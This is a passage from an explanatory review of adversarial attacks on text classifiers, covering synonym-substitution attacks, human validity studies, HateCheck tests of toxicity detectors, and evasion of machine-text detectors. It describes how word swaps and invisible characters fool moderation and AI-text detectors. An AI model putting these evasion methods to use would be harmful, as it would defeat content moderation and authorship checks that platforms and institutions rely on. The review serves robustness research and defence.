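An attack usually replaces several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every replacement in a text would be acceptable. If v is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that replace i words, then

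share of valid attacks ≈ Σ p(i) × v^i

For TextFooler, v is 0.24, so an attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two words the chance is 0.24², or 5.8%, and with three it is 0.24³, or about 1.4%. Averaged over the actual numbers of replacements, the estimated share of successful attacks that were valid by this standard is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

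Multiplying the probabilities assumes that replacements in a text are independent, which they are not. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is, if anything, too generous. Most of the attacks choose the last replacement for its similarity, so it is probably better than average. Readers are also less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone.

The estimate could also be well below the true share, because good replacements may cluster. Some texts consist mostly of words with close synonyms, and others do not. If good replacements clustered completely, 24% of the attacks with three replacements would be valid instead of 1.4%. Even then, 76% of those attacks would contain at least one replacement that readers rejected, so the finding that most of TextFooler's attacks are invalid doesn't depend on assuming that replacements are independent.

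Under this definition, a single poor replacement makes an attack invalid, even in an 80-word review that is otherwise unchanged. "Inordinately recommend" therefore fails, although the reviewer's opinion is still clear.

### A minimum similarity and a defence

Hauser and colleagues also reran the attacks with a minimum word similarity of 0.5, which is still lenient. BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 93.5% to 49.5% on Yelp and from 79.4% to 20.7% on AG's News. TextFooler already had this minimum. The researchers kept its thresholds but made it compare each altered sentence with the original text instead of the previous altered version, and its success rate fell from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp and from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News.

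The same researchers suspected that much of the attacks' remaining success came from feeding BERT text unlike anything in its training data, so they trained it on text of that kind. In each training batch, they used gradients to find the most important words, up to 40% of each text. They replaced these words with random neighbours whose similarity was above 0.5, favouring the less similar ones, and trained BERT on both the original and the altered batch.

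They also added a step that runs when the detector is in use. It makes eight copies of the incoming text, replaces a random 40% of the non-stop words in each with neighbours, adds up the classifier's scores and takes the label with the highest total. An adversarial example depends on a particular combination of words, which random replacements tend to break.

| Texts and attack | Success against normal BERT | With altered training texts | With both steps |
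|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, TextFooler | 90.5% | 29.8% | 4.4% |
| Yelp, BERT-Attack with minimum similarity | 49.5% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| AG's News, TextFooler | 85.0% | 52.4% | 3.9% |
| AG's News, BERT-Attack with minimum similarity | 20.7% | 18.6% | 3.7% |

Together, the two steps lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by less than one percentage point. The altered training texts were also quick to make. On AG's News, training took five and a half hours, compared with 160 hours for a method that generates new adversarial examples throughout training. However, TextFooler had a lower success rate against the slower method (34.5% instead of 52.4%).

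The figures in the last column are probably too optimistic. The researchers used the attacks to find texts that fooled the classifier without the random copies, then checked whether adding the copies reversed the verdict. An attacker who queried the whole system could search for texts that fool it even with the copies. Hauser and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because random answers make it harder to tell which words matter, but they did not test it.

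On Yelp, the gains from training on altered texts support the idea that unfamiliar wording causes many of the errors. On AG's News, however, the extra training lowered BERT-Attack's success rate by only two points, which does not support that idea. BERT-Attack's replacements were also much more common words than TextFooler's. On AG's News, its median replacement occurred 344 times in the training data, compared with 18 times for TextFooler's.

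BERT-Attack may instead work by adding evidence for the wrong label. On Yelp, 75% of the words it removed were relatively more frequent in reviews with the correct label, but only 36% of the words it inserted were. Some of these insertions probably change the opinion the review expresses. Others may only be words that unhappy customers use more, and a detector that responds to those is relying on a surface feature.

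### Why the candidates are poor

Chiang and Lee looked for the cause of the low ratings in how attacks choose and filter candidate replacements. They examined 4,140 AG's News items in which PWWS's substitutions had fooled BERT. For each of the 26,600 replaced words, they used software to identify which of its WordNet senses applied, then checked whether the replacement was a synonym for that sense.

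Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense the original word had in its sentence. Another 75.4% were synonyms for another of its senses, and about 4% were different forms of the same word. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "recommend" means "express a good opinion of", so "commend" would match. "Urge" is a synonym only when "recommend" means advising someone to act. In one altered news item, "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became "company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides".

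Software that assigns word senses makes mistakes, so some of the mismatches may not be real. But human judges, looking at a different sample of texts, had accepted an even smaller share of PWWS's replacements in context, 13%.

The other attacks start from worse lists of candidates. Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News and used several methods to generate 30 candidates each per word. Counter-fitted embeddings, which TextFooler uses, gave an average of 0.22 synonyms with the right sense per 30 candidates. BERT gave 0.14 when the original word was left in the input, as in BERT-Attack, and 0.08 when the word was masked. About 28 of the 30 candidates from each source were not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the original word.

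These counts probably understate the number of usable candidates, because a word can preserve the meaning of a particular sentence without being a synonym in WordNet, and no human judges checked the 28 "other" words. The counts also describe the lists before an attack's filters remove some of the worst candidates. If the filters worked well, a poor list would mainly lower the attack's success rate, but Chiang and Lee found that the filters do not work well.

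The researchers tested how well word similarity separates synonyms with the right sense from other kinds of replacement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Counter-fitted embeddings scored 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.63 against synonyms with the wrong sense. They scored 0.43, worse than guessing, against different forms of the same word, because "recommends", for example, lies closer to "recommend" than "commend" does.

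Sentence encoders did less well. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each news item and compared the encoder's embeddings of a window around the change, before and after. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as little as synonyms did. Even with random common words, it stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher, and attacks often set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. A high threshold guarantees little. BAE's was 0.936, the strictest of the four attacks that Hauser and colleagues tested, yet BAE received the lowest ratings.

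Hauser and colleagues did find that people accepted more replacements as word or sentence similarity rose. Both findings can be true because requiring a high minimum similarity removes many unrelated words but does not separate the right synonym from a merely related word.

The strict version of TextFooler has the same problem. Requiring a word similarity of 0.9 leaves mostly different forms of the same word, and the grammar check often misses the ungrammatical ones. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct sentences, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per sentence. They conclude that many of the strict attack's successes are ungrammatical changes of word form.

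Morris and colleagues describe one such success, in which replacing "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's classification. The plural is odd in a review of one film, but the advice is the same. Bad grammar makes an altered text easier to notice, which matters if the attacker has to deceive a human reader. The changed classification is still a failure of the detector, because a detector that tracked meaning would not be affected by an error that leaves the meaning intact.

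Newer attacks still have problems with candidates from masked language models. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that replaces some words with such candidates and deletes others. Human evaluators judged that 7% of its altered texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these texts targeted an adversarially trained RoBERTa model, which may have forced the attack to make more drastic changes.

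### When the label survives but the meaning does not

The largest of these human studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), measured labels and meaning separately. It surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of at most 50 words. Nine attacks produced the altered reviews, all of which fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

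Each participant first saw five original and five altered texts, one at a time. They labelled each text as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later, they saw four other altered texts beside their originals and rated whether each kept the original's meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

| Texts | Correct label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Suspected computer alteration |
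|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |

Participants mislabeled 28.1% of the altered texts and 11.2% of the originals, so the attacks raised the error rate by about 17 percentage points. On texts altered by BAE, people did little better than guessing, so many of its "successes" against DistilBERT are texts with no clear right answer.

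BERT-Attack lowered people's accuracy by about 18 points in this study, compared with six in Li and colleagues' own test on IMDB. Text length may explain much of the difference. The attack leaves most of a long IMDB review unchanged, so a reader can still infer the label from the unchanged text. A text of 50 words or fewer gives the reader less context.

People labelled texts altered by TextFooler almost as accurately as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. But they rated how well the altered texts kept the original meaning at only 2.47, about halfway between "somehow" and "almost". TextFooler therefore usually preserves a review's sentiment, but not everything the review says.

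Dyrmishi and colleagues gave equal weight to lightly and heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of the words changed, so their averages may not reflect what an attack normally produces. Heavier changes lowered the ratings for meaning but had no clear effect on whether people chose the right label.

For some purposes, substitutions only need to preserve the text's correct label. Someone trying to get an insult past a toxicity detector needs the altered comment to remain insulting, but it doesn't have to express exactly the same thought. If people still recognise the insult and the detector doesn't, the detector has made an error that matters. TextFooler's results with DistilBERT show many such errors, whether or not the substitutions preserved the finer meaning.

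However, the original argument is that the detector gave different verdicts on two texts with the same meaning, so it isn't enough for the correct label to stay the same. If the altered review says something slightly different in strange English, the change in meaning or the strangeness may have caused the detector's error. It is still an error, but it doesn't show that the detector ignores meaning.

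### Valid examples under strict rules

Some valid adversarial examples remain even after strict filtering. From 9,595 short film reviews used to train BERT, the strict version of TextFooler produced 825 altered reviews that fooled the classifier, compared with 7,382 for the original version. People agreed on average that the strict attack preserved meaning, although some of the 825 altered reviews may not have.

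People can also find such replacements by hand. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants who replaced words fooled a sentiment classifier in about half of the cases. A separate group of readers judged that the text kept its original sentiment in 58% of these successful attacks, so roughly 29% of all attempts fooled the classifier without changing the sentiment. In the other 42% of successful attacks, the sentiment changed even though people chose the replacements, so automatic searches are not the only source of bad replacements.

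Later attacks use language models to improve the altered texts. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that people and GPT-4 rated its replacements much higher than those of earlier attacks such as TextFooler. In one example, TextFooler had changed "rewarded with some fine acting" to "recompense with some wondrous acting".

*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) tested altered versions of invented personal stories on people as well as on a detector. Given a short summary of each story, 244 participants rated how realistic the original or altered version was. They rated the altered stories as highly as the originals. This suggests that the changes preserved the main content, although a realistic story can still differ from the original in its details.

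The strict version of TextFooler provides the best available estimate of how often substitutions can preserve a text's meaning and still change the classifier's verdict. It fooled BERT on 5% to 15% of the texts that BERT had originally classified correctly. This range could be too high, because some of the successful substitutions still alter the meaning. It could also be too low, because an attack limited to single words can't try most paraphrases, and Hauser and colleagues note that a similarity minimum of 0.9 excludes many replacements that people accept.

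The entailment study by Arakelyan and colleagues avoids most of these difficulties because it used fluent rewordings and did not search for errors, and some of the models' answers still changed. Together with the strict attack's successes, this supports the limited claim that BERT-generation models do not track meaning reliably, since their answers sometimes change when only the wording has changed. BERT-Attack's success rate of over 90% on Yelp does not show that they fail to track meaning in nine reviews out of ten.

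## Should a detector judge meaning alone?

Sites use toxicity detectors to find insults, and people can express the same insult in many different words. It seems to follow that a detector should judge what a text means, and that the wording should affect the verdict only when it affects the meaning. The full argument has four steps:

1. What a text says settles whether it has the property the detector looks for, such as being insulting.
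2. Rewording a text without changing its meaning therefore leaves the property in place.
3. Writers can choose their wording.
4. A detector that responds to the wording itself will therefore make mistakes, and writers can steer it by rewording.

Morris and colleagues state as a general rule that if the meaning of an input stays the same, so does the correct output. Synonym-substitution attacks rely on this rule, because it is why a changed verdict counts as an error.

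Writers' freedom to reword matters mainly when a detector is used to steer what they write. In a comment section, a writer who gets a warning can try again with different words. If a historian runs a toxicity detector on an archive of old letters, it will still misjudge insults in unusual words, but nobody can reword the letters to exploit those mistakes.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Let m(x) be the meaning of a text x, and let g be a rule that assigns a verdict to each meaning, such as a site's policy on insults. A detector f judges by meaning alone if, for every text,

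f(x) = g(m(x))

When two texts mean the same thing, g receives the same input for both and must return the same verdict. This property is called semantic invariance, and synonym-substitution attacks are designed to show that a detector lacks it.

However, a detector can satisfy the equation and still be useless. Suppose g returns "safe" for every meaning. The equation then holds, and no rewording can change a verdict. The attack success rate is zero because the detector is always right about harmless texts and has no correct verdicts on harmful texts for an attacker to overturn.

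A good detector also needs semantic sensitivity, which means that its verdict changes when a change of meaning changes the correct label, however small the edit. If h is the rule that gives the correct label for each meaning, then g has to agree with h. Three edits to the sentence "the plot was terrible" show what this requires of a detector that flags negative reviews:

| Edit | Meaning | Correct label | Verdict should |
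|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" to "dire" | Same | Same | Stay |
| "terrible" to "brilliant" | Different | Different | Change |
| "plot" to "acting" | Different | Same | Stay |

SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service, behaved almost like a detector that always answers "safe". Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested it in *HateCheck* on short hateful and harmless statements. It correctly classified 86.6% of the harmless statements but only 9.0% of the hateful ones. Its overall accuracy was 33.2%, compared with 31.2% for a detector that calls every statement harmless.

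SiftNinja did respond to some words. It flagged half of the hateful statements that used slurs, but also four in five of the harmless statements in which people used a slur for their own group in a friendly way. SiftNinja might have looked robust in a test that only reworded harmless statements.

### Edits that should change the verdict

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to test sensitivity. A contrast set is a small group of texts that experts make by editing one test text, usually so that its correct label changes. The experts keep most of the original wording and work without consulting a model, so that the set doesn't target one model's quirks. A model's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which it classifies every text correctly, including the original.

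Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets. An attacker tries to change the verdict without changing the correct label, while the editor of a contrast set changes the correct label and checks whether the verdict changes too.

The editors reversed the opinion in each of 488 film reviews. In one, they changed a director's effort that "add[s] up to so very little" to one that has "come to fruition". BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original test reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones. It classified both versions correctly for 77.8% of the reviews, a measure called contrast consistency. Researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions in a sample of at least 100 pairs, so the edits made the reviews little or no harder for people.

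These figures also indicate that in nearly all the pairs where BERT made an error, it gave both versions the same label even though the opinion had been reversed. BERT's error rates of 6.2% on the originals and 15.8% on the reversed versions add up to 22.0%, almost the same as the 22.2% of pairs with at least one error, so it can hardly ever have got both versions wrong. With only two labels, a classifier that gets exactly one version wrong must have labelled both the same. This reasoning assumes that BERT's 93.8% accuracy also holds for the originals of these 488 reviews.

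The film-review test is fairly easy. Its editors often changed several phrases at once, so even a detector that relied on individual words would have had plenty of new words to judge by. Models did worse on some other tasks. In a reading-comprehension test, where edits included replacing "shortest" with "longest" in a question, one model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2.

Gardner and colleagues point out that a high score on contrast sets does not prove that a model understands the texts, because the editors can try only a few of the possible changes. Failures are more informative, since each one reveals a change that people notice but the model misses.

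### Hateful phrases in harmless sentences

HateCheck applies the same idea to hate speech. To find out what detectors get wrong, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed staff at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They wrote 29 groups of test cases, 18 hateful and 11 harmless, and built the harmless ones as close contrasts to hateful ones. Five people labelled each case. The researchers dropped cases where fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with other cases made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

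They tested Perspective API in December 2020, along with two BERT models they had trained on different collections of tweets. The table gives the percentage of cases each classified correctly.

| Kind of case | Example or description | Correct label | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred | "I hate [group]." | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
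| Negated hatred | "No [group] deserves to die." | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Quoting hatred to condemn it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Praise | "I love [group]." | Harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Swearing | Swear words aimed at nobody | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

Perspective flagged 96% of the statements that negate something hateful, such as "No [group] deserves to die". The word "no" reverses the meaning, but it hardly affected the result. People who object to hate speech often repeat it, and Perspective flagged more than four in five of these objections too.

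The results for swearing show that the detectors did more than match words against a list. They accepted nearly all the harmless swearing. Perspective also caught every hateful statement that contained a swear word, and the BERT models caught 83% and 73%. The detectors had apparently learned to use the context of swear words but not of phrases like "deserves to die". The two BERT models have the same architecture, but one accepted far more of the praise than the other, so much of the difference must come from their training data.

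HateCheck concentrates on difficult cases, so these percentages are not the error rates a site would see on ordinary comments. The results for Perspective also depend on the researchers' choices to use its "identity attack" score instead of its toxicity score and to flag anything above 0.5. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms and more misses.

### False alarms on group names and dialect

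Newer services still make similar mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues report in their 2025 audit that five commercial moderation services flagged too much speech that opposes hatred and too many slurs reclaimed by the groups they target. Google's general moderation service, which is separate from Perspective, did especially badly with statements that mention certain groups. In one test of 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, it flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

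A service can also look good or bad depending on which error the tester counts. On a collection of mostly explicit comments, Google's service missed 1.8% of the harmful ones, far fewer than Perspective did. But it flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones, while Perspective flagged 3.3%.

Hartmann and colleagues also compared neutral statements that differed only in the group they mentioned, to isolate the effect of the group's name. Replacing one group with another changes the meaning but not the correct label, just as replacing "plot" with "acting" does in a negative review. A detector that changes its score has responded to a difference in meaning that should not matter. It could do this and still be semantically invariant, because the two statements mean different things.

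Dialect causes the opposite problem, because speakers of different dialects can say the same thing in different words. Hartmann and colleagues cite research by Sap and colleagues, who found that features of African-American English correlate more strongly with hate speech than features of what they call "White-Aligned English". A detector that has learned this correlation will flag some people for the way they normally write. These people are not trying to fool the detector, so there is a case for semantic invariance even without attackers.

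### How training for invariance can reduce sensitivity

A model trained to ignore small changes may also ignore small changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. In one image, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5 to human readers, but models trained to resist changes of that size still classified it as a 3.

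One model the researchers tested came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test images, changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4 could not alter the model's correct answer. The researchers altered 100 images within this limit, trying to change the digit that people saw. The model gave the original label for 96% of the altered images but agreed with human evaluators on only 63%. When a researcher altered 50 images by hand, the model agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but some of the changes it covered turned one digit into another.

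Models without this kind of training did better on such images. An ordinary model agreed with people on 51% of the images that the automatic method had turned into a different digit, while five hardened models each agreed with people on between 8% and 27%.

Tramèr and colleagues trace the conflict to the measure of similarity. They call a distance measure aligned with the correct labels if, for any input x,

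dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

whenever x₁ has the same label as x and x₂ has a different one. Counting changed pixels fails this test for images, and counting changed words fails it for text. A faithful paraphrase of "the plot was terrible" may share none of its main words, while "the plot was not terrible" adds only one. If a developer trains a detector to ignore every change up to the size of the paraphrase, it will ignore the negation too. A smaller limit excludes the negation but leaves the detector free to respond to the paraphrase. Sentence encoders do not solve this, since Chiang and Lee found that antonyms lowered the similarity score about as little as synonyms did.

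An aligned measure would make the detector unnecessary. Someone could take one labelled example of each kind and give every new text the label of the closer example, which would be correct by definition. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself. An attack's similarity check therefore cannot be a perfect guide to whether the label has changed, whatever threshold the researcher sets.

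*Balanced Adversarial Training*, by Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), reports that the conflict also appears in text. They trained BERT on MultiNLI, the entailment dataset, and attacked it with synonyms and antonyms. A synonym attack succeeded if it changed the model's answer. An antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the model's answer stayed the same. In a similar test on pairs of questions, "difference" was replaced with "sameness" in "What's the difference between analog and digital system?", and BERT was still 97.6% confident that the question duplicated the other one in the pair.

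| Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Random synonyms swapped in during training | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Conventional adversarial training | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Balanced training with synonyms and antonyms | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Training on random synonyms gave the best protection against synonym attacks, but it made BERT more likely to miss an antonym. Accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed, so a standard test would not have revealed this problem. Balanced training moves the model's representation of a text closer to that of its synonym version and further from that of its antonym version. This almost halved the antonym attack's success but protected less well against synonym attacks than training on random synonyms did.

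Conventional adversarial training reduced the synonym attack's success without raising the antonym attack's, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Part of the trade-off in the random-synonym training may come from the choice of synonyms. Chen and colleagues took them from GloVe, where opposites can be close neighbours, so they may have trained BERT to ignore some real changes of meaning. They acknowledge that replacing a word with its antonym does not always change the correct answer.

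Neither of these tasks involves detecting harmful text. Chen and colleagues also tried a toxicity dataset, but left it out because their attack of adding toxic words succeeded almost every time, leaving no trade-off to study. A detector that measured meaning correctly would have both semantic invariance and sensitivity, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the two conflict in principle. The difficulty comes from training the detector with a poor substitute for sameness of meaning.

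### Does the meaning settle the label?

The argument began with the claim that a text's meaning determines whether it has the property in question. Slurs are a problem for this claim. Two sentences can be identical except that one uses a slur for a group and the other uses the group's ordinary name. Both make the same factual claim about the same people, but only the one with the slur is abusive. If meaning covers only what words refer to, the two sentences have the same meaning but different correct labels, so the claim is false.

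The claim that a detector should judge meaning alone still holds if meaning also includes connotation, the attitude that a choice of word conveys. A slur expresses contempt that the ordinary name does not, so replacing one with the other changes the meaning. A toxicity detector needs this wider sense because much of what it is meant to find is contempt.

Some of what a slur conveys depends on the history of that word. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which adapts the HateCheck tests to ten languages, keeps the tests for hateful slurs. It drops those for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look the same as slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents for them.

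Detectors also learn about each slur separately. Röttger and colleagues tested harmless, reclaimed uses of five slurs. One of the BERT models classified every case correctly for one slur, 89.5% for another, and none for the other three. It had learned that certain words are often harmless, but not that people can reclaim a slur.

Recognising coded language requires background knowledge. ToxiGen, the partly machine-written collection in which Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful statements, includes a sentence that ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. It contains no slur and names no group, but any reader who knows what melanin does will recognise the racism. Other coded expressions are harder to recognise because only members of a particular community know that a harmless-looking word stands for a group. To catch these, a detector needs information about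 how people currently use the word, which a dictionary or an old training set may not contain.

Despite its poor result on ToxiGen, Perspective could partly distinguish hateful statements from harmless ones. When one of each is picked at random from the collection, Perspective gives the hateful one the higher score 82.9% of the time. Many hateful statements therefore scored higher than harmless ones but still fell below the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that threshold settings contribute to such errors. Even so, a site that used the audit's threshold would have let most of the hateful statements through.

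An ironic sentence can mean the opposite of its literal meaning. "Another masterpiece from this director" may be praise or a complaint, depending on what the writer thought of the earlier films. A sentiment detector should respond to what the writer means, so m(x) has to include more than the literal meaning. The rest of the review often makes clear what the writer means, but sometimes the text alone is not enough to tell.

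Humour raises another question about the rule g. Röttger and colleagues left humorous statements out of HateCheck because people disagree about which ones are hateful. One of their interviewees said, "it's a value judgment thing". Two moderators can agree completely on what a joke means and still disagree about whether a site should allow it. Understanding the text better cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about the site's policy. The argument for judging by meaning assumes that somebody has already chosen a policy.

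### Speakers, situations and facts

Some labels depend on facts that are not in the text. A sentence containing a slur can be friendly when written by a member of the group it targets, but the same sentence may be abusive when an outsider writes it. "I will hurt you" is a threat in a message to a stranger, but it may be harmless between friends playing a game. HateCheck does not test such cases because each of its statements must have a clear label without any surrounding conversation.

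If c stands for the context, including the speaker, the correct label is

y = h(m(x, c), c)

Context can affect both what a sentence means and what follows from that meaning. If the same text has different correct labels in two contexts, a detector that receives only the text must be wrong in one of them. A better model of language cannot remove this error, but information about the conversation might.

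A fake-news detector cannot determine whether a claim is false from its meaning alone. "The mayor resigned on Tuesday" means the same thing whether or not the mayor resigned, so the detector would have to compare the claim with other evidence. If it has only the article, it can at best estimate how likely such a claim is to be false.

These cases show that a text's meaning is not always enough for a verdict, but they do not undermine semantic invariance. If "The mayor resigned on Tuesday" is false, so is "The mayor stepped down on Tuesday." If a message threatens a stranger, a faithful paraphrase from the same sender does too. For properties like these, rewording a text without changing its meaning leaves the correct label unchanged, as long as the context stays fixed and "meaning" includes attitude and use. A detector's verdict should therefore stay the same as well, even if the detector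 needs more than the meaning to reach it.

The argument becomes true by definition if a researcher decides that two texts differ in meaning whenever their correct labels differ, because no evidence could then count against it. The researcher therefore has to establish whether the texts mean the same thing before looking at the labels or the detector's output. One way is to ask readers directly, as Morris and colleagues did. Readers would probably accept "dire" for "terrible" in a film review, but they would reject a slur in place of a group's ordinary name.

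Using "meaning" in the wider sense leaves attackers with fewer valid adversarial examples, because the more attitude and tone count as part of the meaning, the fewer replacements preserve it.

### Detectors of style and origin

Some classifiers should judge wording, not just meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" may keep the meaning but change the correct label from Modern to Early Modern. In that case, a classifier that uses only meaning will give both versions the same label and get one of them wrong.

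Machine-text detectors are also an exception. A language model and a person can both write a clear summary of the same article, with the same content, so most of the evidence about which of them wrote a given summary is in the choice of words. That evidence is only statistical, because the label depends on how the text was produced, and a person and a model can write the same sentence, especially a short one.

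*Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) divides these detectors into three families. Metric-based detectors use a language model to calculate how probable the text's words are and compare the result with a threshold. Fine-tuned detectors learn to distinguish labelled human and machine texts. Watermark detectors check for a statistical pattern that the generating model's developer added by making the model slightly favour certain tokens. Reducing a text to its meaning alone would erase any watermark and remove most of the evidence that the other two families use.

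A machine-text detector should still give the same verdict after some edits, but these are the edits that preserve a text's origin instead of its meaning. Correcting a few spelling mistakes in a student's essay does not make a machine its author, so the corrections should not change the verdict. Likewise, a machine-written essay remains largely machine-written after someone replaces a few words.

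Most evaluations test only one side of this requirement, because they compare altered machine-written texts with unaltered human ones. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, altered both kinds of text and tested nine detectors on two large English collections. They set each detector's threshold to falsely flag 1% of unaltered human texts, and kept the same threshold for the altered texts.

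They also measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If S is the detector's score, H and M are the unaltered human and machine texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ are the altered ones, the two ways of testing are

one-sided: AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

two-sided: AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

The difference was greatest for invisible characters, which change the tokens a detector receives but not what a reader sees. One simple detector uses the average log-probability of a text's tokens. Its AUROC was 0.75 on unaltered texts and rose to almost 1.00 when only the machine texts contained invisible characters. When the human texts contained them too, the AUROC fell to 0.58, because the detector was responding to the characters instead of the author.

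At the fixed threshold, this detector flagged 98% of the altered human texts in one collection and all 1,440 in the other. Binoculars, a stronger detector that compares the outputs of two language models, flagged 62% in the first collection and 31% in the second. A one-sided test misses these errors, just as a test of invariance alone fails to show that a detector that always answers "safe" is useless.

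The operator can easily prevent the errors near 100% by removing invisible characters before scoring a text. When Shill and Nandi did so, the simple detector's false alarms fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. The result suggests that skipping this step is a serious risk, but it does not show how well a detector works when the words themselves are changed.

Replacing words with synonyms, by contrast, hardly ever caused false accusations. The seven detectors that rely on word probabilities flagged at most 0.3% of the altered human texts. But the replacements did make machine texts harder to find, and the share that Binoculars caught fell from 74% to 30%. Shill and Nandi explain that language models tend to produce probable words, so replacing those words with less likely synonyms removes much of the evidence that a machine wrote the text. Cleaning the text cannot restore that evidence, because nothing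 marks a synonym as a replacement.

Binoculars could still distinguish human from machine texts fairly well when both contained synonyms. Its two-sided AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.85 for unaltered texts. But the substitutions lowered the scores of both, so most machine texts fell below a threshold chosen for unaltered texts.

At the fixed threshold, the study's two trained classifiers caught 23% and 24% of the unaltered machine texts, fewer than Binoculars did. With synonyms they caught 17% and 16%, a drop of between a quarter and a third. Their one-sided AUROC fell by less than 0.03, so they seemed resistant to synonyms by that measure.

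Machine paraphrasing makes the correct label uncertain. Binoculars flagged 14% of the human texts after a paraphrasing model had rewritten them. Shill and Nandi count these as false alarms, and in one sense they are, because a person wrote the originals. But a machine chose many of the words in the rewritten versions. Whether the detector was wrong depends on whether a school or publisher wants to know who had the ideas or who wrote the sentences.

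Detectors of origin can also fail without any substitutions. At a threshold that flagged 1% of full-length human texts, one trained classifier flagged 61% after researchers cut the texts to 50 words. Another detector, Binoculars, separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing perfectly but did worse than guessing on text from an older model called MPT. The texts date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models. Still, the results show that these detectors pick up the habits of particular language models. Relying on those habits is reasonable, but it can't prove who wrote a given text.

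### Surface features and ordinary accuracy

Someone might object that a detector would be less accurate on the texts it normally receives if it ignored useful words. Slurs, for example, are more common in abuse than in friendly conversation, so a detector that ignored them would miss some abuse. Gardner and colleagues concede the same about "amazing" in film reviews in their later work on word–label correlations.

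Tramèr and colleagues offer a mathematical example of how such evidence can be both useful and misleading. Each input has a correct label z, which is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, defines the label, and another, x₂, merely tends to agree with it. The probability that x₂ equals z is

(1 + 1/k) / 2

where k is greater than 1. In the full range of possible inputs, k is large. If it is 100, x₂ agrees with the label 50.5% of the time, which makes it almost worthless. But people who build a dataset tend to leave out unusual cases, and the example represents this with a much smaller k. If k is 1.02, x₂ agrees with the label 99% of the time.

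A model that used only x₂ would then be right on about 99% of the test data, even though x₂ has no part in defining the label. On data that included the unusual cases missing from the dataset, its accuracy would fall towards 50%. By analogy, x₁ could be what a comment says about a group and x₂ the presence of a slur. If the dataset contains few reclaimed slurs and few people quoting abuse to condemn it, a detector can do very well by flagging slurs.

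The objection is therefore correct about ordinary accuracy, as long as new texts resemble the test data. They may not if writers change their wording in response to the detector, or if some groups write differently from the people whose texts filled the dataset. In the second case, the detector repeatedly misclassifies the same people's writing, and it may be reasonable to accept slightly lower average accuracy to avoid that.

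A detector can also use a slur as evidence without treating it as decisive. In the HateCheck failure, "deserves to die" outweighed the "no" at the start of the sentence, even though the "no" reversed its meaning. A detector that weighed context properly could still use the phrase as evidence in ordinary cases and accept the negated version.

### Inferring meaning from wording

Another objection is that a detector never receives a meaning. It receives a string of characters and must work out the meaning from them, so it cannot help responding to the wording. This is true, and it means that the function m in the ideal is something a detector can only estimate. A real detector computes

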